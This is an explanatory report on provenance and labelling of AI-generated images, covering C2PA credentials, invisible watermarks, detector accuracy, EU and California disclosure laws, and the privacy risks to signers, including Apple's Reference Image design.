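An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels, so it stays in the picture when the metadata is lost. It can serve as what C2PA calls a soft binding. The generator stores a copy of the manifest in an online database under an identification number and embeds that number in the picture. If someone finds a copy without its manifest, a decoder can read the number and fetch the stored manifest. Digimarc sells watermarks of this kind. OpenAI uses the SynthID watermark more simply, as a separate sign that one of its tools processed the file.

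Meta's Pixel Seal is a watermark that can survive damage to an image. It embeds 256 bits, and a detector compares the bits it reads with the expected ones. An unmarked image matches about half of them by chance. Nemecek, He and colleagues tested Pixel Seal in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), setting the detection threshold at 75%. They compressed 500 marked images, cropped a tenth off them, or put them through a simulated screenshot. The lowest match after any of these changes was 90%, so the detector found every mark.

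Heavier edits do more damage to watermarks. In July 2026 Reuters tested Meta's detector on 40 pictures from its Muse Image generator, which embeds a watermark called Content Seal. The detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size, GDN Online reports. Meta answered that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. Deliberate attacks are even harder to resist. Young and colleagues cite methods that remove leading watermarks almost completely with little visible damage. They also warn that a public detector can help attackers, who can keep editing a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark.

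More people can now check for watermarks themselves. Google released its SynthID detector globally on 7 October 2026 and plans to cover Apple's models (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). Such tools have become more necessary because Google has let users remove the visible marks from its AI output since August (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). The invisible mark stays, but viewers need a detector to find it.

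Microsoft's report argues for linking watermarks to manifests instead of relying on either alone. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (compact summaries of a picture's appearance that software compares with a database). Only two situations gave high confidence. Either the file has a valid manifest that matches it, or the manifest is missing but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. The hash check is necessary because a watermark can survive edits that change a picture's meaning, and attackers have copied watermarks from one picture to another.

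This requirement limits the remedy where people need it most, because once a platform has recompressed a photo, the recovered manifest no longer matches and the result drops to low confidence. The report recommends that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic investigators. On today's platforms, those tools would then show nothing for many files whose watermarks still work. It might be more useful to show the recovered record with a thumbnail of the signed original, so that viewers can compare the thumbnail with the file in front of them, although Young and colleagues would want any such result clearly separated from a full match.

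### When accurate signals mislead

Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. In one that requires no forgery, an attacker takes a genuine photo of an embarrassing event, uses an AI tool to erase a trivial background detail, and posts the result. The new manifest correctly records that someone used AI. If a platform reduces this to a label such as "AI-generated", viewers may dismiss the whole scene. A better display would show the original thumbnail and mark the edited region, so viewers could judge whether the edit mattered. A watermark alone provides neither the thumbnail nor the location of the edit. In the opposite attack, the attacker strips the marks from an AI picture and uses a stolen key to add a camera credential.

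A file's watermark and its manifest can also contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images, watermarked them as AI-made, and signed them with manifests that recorded only an edit in a photo program and left out the field for AI origin. All the manifests were cryptographically valid, and all the watermarks were detectable. When the team submitted an example to the public Verify website, the site displayed it as human-edited and warned only that it didn't recognise the certificate. The team had signed with its own test certificate, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could get a trusted result from a certified product.

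To fix this, the team runs both checks and compares the results. Their software flagged every contradiction and correctly sorted all 3,500 test images. The perfect score is partly due to the set-up, since the team used a single robust watermark and knew which one to look for. A contradiction doesn't show which signal is wrong, because someone could have copied an AI watermark onto a real photo. But it gives a newsroom or platform a reason to stop and investigate that neither check would provide alone.

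### Where detection software helps

Detection software looks for statistical traces of generation in the picture itself. It doesn't rely on the generator adding a mark, so it can be the only automated test available when a deceiver has used an open model or removed every mark. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors are right about 95% of the time on known generators when nobody has tried to fool them. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors did much worse, and attacks that cut the share of deepfakes detected to below 30% in some cases.

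Ordinary handling of images also makes detectors less reliable. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from a benchmark that includes re-digitised images, such as photographs of a screen. One of the stronger detectors scored 89.6% overall but 64.3% on those images. Detectors can also learn patterns specific to certain generators and fail on images from new ones.

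When fakes are rare, most of a detector's warnings can be wrong even if it is 95% accurate. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are fake, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 95 fakes but also flags 495 genuine pictures, so about five in six of its warnings are wrong. Such a detector is good enough to choose pictures for a human to examine, but not to justify accusing someone of faking one.

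YouTube's rules reflect this difference in reliability. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, creators can remove a label applied by YouTube's internal detection system, but not one based on stronger evidence. This makes it easy for creators to correct a mistaken detection, but also for dishonest creators to remove a correct label.

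## Legal duties to mark AI content, and the privacy of people who sign

New laws in the EU and California require disclosure that a file was made by AI. A credential can carry this disclosure, but the same signed record can also identify the person who made the file. Privacy and human rights groups fear that people will end up disclosing their identity along with their use of AI.

### From pledges to the EU's AI Act

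In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made a voluntary promise to the White House to develop ways to tell users when content is AI-generated. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies signed a voluntary accord against deceptive AI in that year's elections. The accord gave C2PA's standard as one example of how to mark where content came from.

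Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop generative AI systems, to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Deployers, the people and organisations that use such systems, must visibly disclose that an image, video or sound recording is a deepfake. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Mistral began attaching manifests on the day this grace period ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

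Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity from the duty on deployers, which could cover a large share of those who post AI content on social media. Article 50 also doesn't require platforms to label what their users upload. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. EU law therefore only indirectly encourages platforms to read the marks it requires generators to insert.

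The European Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026. They say that cropping a photo, adjusting its colour or compressing it does not count as AI manipulation, but removing an object or altering a face does. The guidelines are non-binding, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

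Article 50 doesn't name C2PA or any other standard. Providers that sign a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, commit to combining digitally signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). That summary doesn't tie the marks to one standard. A Content Credential can supply the signed metadata, but the provider has to get the watermark elsewhere. The Commission concluded on 8 July that the code adequately covers the legal duties, so providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, as Morais Leitão's *European Commission Confirms the Code of Practice* explains. C2PA is therefore not compulsory in the EU, but it is an obvious way to meet the code's metadata commitment.

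### California's wider net

California's AI Transparency Act took effect alongside the EU rules. State senator Josh Becker had worked with EU lawmakers on the legislation, according to *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026). The legislature passed the Act in 2024 as SB 942, extended it in 2025 with AB 853, and then rewrote much of it with SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately.

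| Who | Main duty | From |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers (EU) | Mark output in machine-readable form | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for existing systems |
| Deployers (EU) | Visibly disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| AI providers (California) | Embed a hidden mark and offer a free checking tool | 2 August 2026, revised 30 September |
| Large online platforms (California) | Detect provenance data and disclose it to users | 1 January 2027 |
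| Sites that host AI models (California) | Keep out systems that don't comply | 1 January 2027 |
| Makers of cameras and phones (California) | Embed a hidden mark by default in new devices | 1 January 2028 |

The dates for platforms and device makers come from the California Legislature's text of AB 853. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) put the penalty under that version at $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

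An AI provider's hidden mark must give the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out what SB 1000 changed. The Act previously covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but now covers any generative system that the public in California can access. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label. The hidden mark must comply or interoperate with widely recognised industry standards, and must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. C2PA is a natural candidate for the standard, but a manifest alone would be unlikely to meet the second condition, since a screenshot removes it. A provider would probably need a watermark too, which would bring California close to the EU's two layers.

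AB 853 goes further than EU law on platforms. Large platforms must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification and let users inspect it, and they must not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. If California enforces this, a repeat in 2027 of the test in which all eight platforms removed a Sora video's credential should turn out differently.

LegalFina's *Section § 22757* explains that the Act's original definitions separate "personal provenance data", which can be associated with a particular user, from "system provenance data", which cannot. SB 1000 generally bars a provider's checking tool from displaying personal information found in a file, unless the person consents. Providers also may not demand more personal information than they strictly need to comply.

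These protections have limits. The rule on checking tools applies to AI providers, but anyone can read a manifest with free software such as c2patool. A provider that logs which account generated which file could also use the unique identifier to find the user, even though the identifier doesn't name anyone.

### Federal policy in the United States

The US federal government has issued guidance but imposed no comparable duty. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required federal agencies to develop guidance on authenticating and labelling digital content. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published its non-binding report on the subject, NIST AI 100-4. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) notes that NIST treats watermarks, provenance, labels and detection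 as complementary techniques, none of which is a complete solution.

The COPIED Act, a Senate bill, would have NIST develop standards for provenance information and would make it illegal to tamper with that information. Senators introduced it in 2024 and again in 2025, but it appears not to have passed.

In January 2025 the US National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada and Britain issued joint guidance encouraging organisations to adopt Content Credentials. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the agencies accept that the standard makes content easier to attribute, but warn that it depends on wide adoption and cannot stop a legitimate signer from signing something misleading.

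### How a name gets into a credential

The C2PA format doesn't require anyone's name. When version 2.0 stopped treating people and organisations as actors in the system, the work on personal identity passed to a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), now called C3A. That group writes an optional extension, the identity assertion, for people who want credit for their work.

Suppose a photographer wants to put a name to a picture. The software lists the hashes of the assertions that the photographer wants to stand behind, and this list must include the hard binding. The photographer, or an identity service acting for them, then signs the list:

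identity signature = Sign(private key of the photographer or service, hashes of the chosen assertions)

The list and signature go into the manifest as another assertion, and the software signs the claim as usual. The product's certificate shows which program made the manifest, and the identity signature shows who vouches for the picture. A manifest without an identity assertion is still complete and can be fully trusted.

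The same group also maintains the "do not train" assertion, which lets owners state whether others may use a work for data mining or AI training. The assertion only records a preference and gives no technical protection, so a company that collects training data can ignore it. The company may also never see it if a platform has stripped the manifest.

Whether names stay optional depends on the products people use. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 World Privacy Forum paper by Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon, found that the specification calls for creators to have a choice, but that a product can override this in practice. It also found that some users of the standard want creators' identities always attached to their content, to protect creators' rights, while some creators don't want anyone to identify them.

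A fictional case in WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (2026) shows how people can disclose their identity without choosing to. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes it at length. A documentary film-maker uses editing software with C2PA support because her distributors require it. During installation she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the program uses CAWG's identity extension to attach her account details to every file she exports, and the switch to turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising, and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file contains her name.

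This scenario requires only a bad default, not AI, a broken key or a hostile government. A careful software company could avoid that default, so the scenario is evidence about how products should work. It doesn't show that the format inevitably exposes people.

### Identifying people who left their names out

A second scenario in the WITNESS report is harder to fix with a better default. A human rights organisation removes its name from footage of war crimes but signs the footage with its usual tool. It uses the same tool to publish under its own name in safer countries. Someone who finds the same tool signature in both sets of credentials, and knows the organisation works in the conflict area, can identify it as the source of the footage.

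The danger depends on how many other people could have made the file. Suppose that 5,000 people in a country use a certain signing app. A manifest gives a phone model that 4% of them own, and a time and district in which 1% of them were active. If these facts are independent of each other, the expected number of users who fit is

5,000 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 2

Together these details nearly identify a person, though no single one does. The numbers are invented, and a popular app would leave more people who could have taken the photo, while a specialist tool for activists would leave fewer. Ordinary photo metadata can also reduce the number of possible people. But anyone can edit that metadata, so a photographer can plausibly deny what it contains, which is much harder to do when it is signed.

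WITNESS also warns about the traces that signing leaves on servers. A program that requests a time-stamp or checks a certificate's status may reveal its user's internet address and when they signed, even if neither appears in the file. Checking a credential can expose viewers in a similar way, for example through the revocation queries that C2PA made optional.

A government could worsen these privacy risks by requiring journalists to register before their work can carry a credential. The standard wouldn't have to change, because the specification doesn't prohibit mandatory identity assertions. Neither Article 50 nor California's Act requires such registration, but laws that require credentials for AI content may spread the tools that a later, more intrusive law would need.

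C2PA acknowledges much of the risk. It publishes harms modelling, for which it says a task force rated possible harms by severity, scale, likelihood and frequency. According to the World Privacy Forum, C2PA accepts in that document that use of its tools "may result in human rights violations" and that state actors might abuse the system. The task force drew on the work of WITNESS, a C2PA member. In *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025), WITNESS describes joining early as a strategic decision. WITNESS has criticisms, but it helped to shape the standard and still thinks provenance tools are increasingly necessary.

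### When a witness needs both proof and anonymity

People who document human rights abuses may need to prove that a recording is genuine while hiding who made it. Paquin's *C2PA Signer Privacy* describes a reporter who wants to show that she belongs to a news organisation without revealing her name. The organisation doesn't want to be able to identify her, because a government might force it to name her. This rules out the simplest solution, in which the organisation gives each reporter a numbered certificate and keeps the list of names.

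Starling Lab, a research centre that applies cryptography to historical and legal records, has tested one half of the problem, how to prove that a picture is authentic. Hypha's *Who took this photo?* (2026) describes the lab's work with Reuters and Canon on a system that authenticated pictures from capture onwards. The Reuters photojournalist Violeta Santos Moura used it in wartime Ukraine in March and April 2023. Because she was a known professional with a cooperating employer, the test gives little evidence about how the system would work for a resident of an occupied town who must stay unknown.

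Such a witness may be safest without a credential. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, which concerns evidence before the International Criminal Court, argues that a missing credential cannot be enough to reject recordings that witnesses, victims or journalists make in conflict zones with ordinary devices. A court can follow that rule because it has time to question people and compare sources. Someone scrolling past the same video usually does neither, and may doubt it because the credential is missing.

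This weakens the most common reply to privacy concerns, which is that credentials are voluntary. C2PA's guidance describes adoption as opt-in, but the film-maker's distributors insisted on credentials, and California will require new cameras and phones to embed a mark by default from 2028. That mark records the device and the time of capture, not the owner's name.

Redaction, the second reply, lets a photographer publish a signed picture without its location. But some types of assertion can't be redacted, the signer's certificate stays in the manifest, and an unredacted copy may already be in circulation. The World Privacy Forum quotes C2PA's warning that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases.

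Redaction also deletes evidence that might matter. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes to keep part of it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a viewer that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proposal uses proofs about straight-line distance. Applied to a location, such a proof could show that the signed position (x, y) satisfies

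(x − a)² + (y − b)² ≤ r²

where (a, b) is the centre of a city and r a radius of, say, ten kilometres. The viewer learns that the camera recorded a position in the city, but not which street.

Similar methods could hide the signer. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) surveys options from pseudonyms to full anonymity. A pseudonym is easy to support, because a certificate can carry an invented name, but it links all of a person's pictures, so anyone who identifies her from one can attribute the rest to her. For full anonymity, a reporter would prove that she holds a valid press credential without revealing which one, and bind that proof to the picture. Paquin helps to develop Crescent, a system for such proofs. Validators would first have to be updated to check them. It would also be harder to revoke a dishonest reporter's credential without affecting other reporters, because nobody could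 tell who had signed a forgery.

### Apple's rival design

Apple, which is not on C2PA's steering committee, announced a different approach in September 2026 with Apple Reference Image, an opt-in camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. In its technical account, Apple (2026) criticises C2PA-based systems for attaching provenance only after capture and for putting photographers at risk by tying an image to a device or person. The second criticism is too broad, because Google's Pixel phones use C2PA and give each photo its own certificate to prevent such links.

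Apple's process has two stages:

1. The image sensor signs the raw pixels before the operating system receives them. The phone's security chip signs other details, such as the zoom setting. Time-stamps from Apple set an earliest and a latest possible time of capture.
2. If the photographer chooses to "develop" the picture, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing private data on servers. The servers check the signatures, turn the raw pixels into a viewable image and have Apple's signing service sign it.

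Every finished image carries the same Apple signature, so an outsider cannot tell whether two images came from the same phone. Signing at the sensor also addresses Buchanan's attack on the Pixel, in which a compromised operating system fed false data to the security chip. Gregory (2026), who worked on C2PA's harms modelling, credits Apple in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* with separating trust in an image from the identity of its maker, and with not needing location data. But Gregory notes that Apple doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of a screen.

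Apple can also revoke a single photo, or every photo from one sensor, without naming the photographer, which is more than Google can do. The tradeoff is that Apple may be able to link two pictures to one phone, though the public cannot. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) reports, citing Apple's privacy notice, that the servers send sensor identifiers and some photo metadata to Apple, and that Apple may keep photo IDs or device information as business records. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports the same objection from developers, who say the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

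Husain and Nguyen also question Apple's promise that nobody, including Apple, can see the pictures during processing. The servers must decrypt the raw pixels to develop them. Before sending anything, a phone checks that the server runs software listed in a public log, but this establishes only which program is running, not everything it does.

To demonstrate the difference, the researchers built a small imitation of the system with two approved programs. Both processed 27 photographs, passed the same checks and returned identical files. One of them also kept a gradient, the set of numbers that a training program uses to adjust a model. For one unit in the model's first layer, with weights w and bias b, dividing two parts of the gradient gives back the input x:

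x = (∂L/∂w) / (∂L/∂b)

Here L is the model's error, and the division works whenever the denominator isn't zero. The team recovered a 64-by-64-pixel version of a photo almost perfectly from about 48 kilobytes of stored data.

The experiment doesn't show that Apple keeps or learns from anyone's pictures, and it didn't run on Apple's servers. Apple also publishes its server software, so outside experts might spot a program that stores gradients if they look. But Husain and Nguyen cite earlier work which found that nobody can fully match the published source code to the programs Apple ships. For most photographers this is reasonable protection. The reporter in Paquin's example, however, would have to accept that Apple might be able to identify her, when even her own newsroom doesn't want that power.
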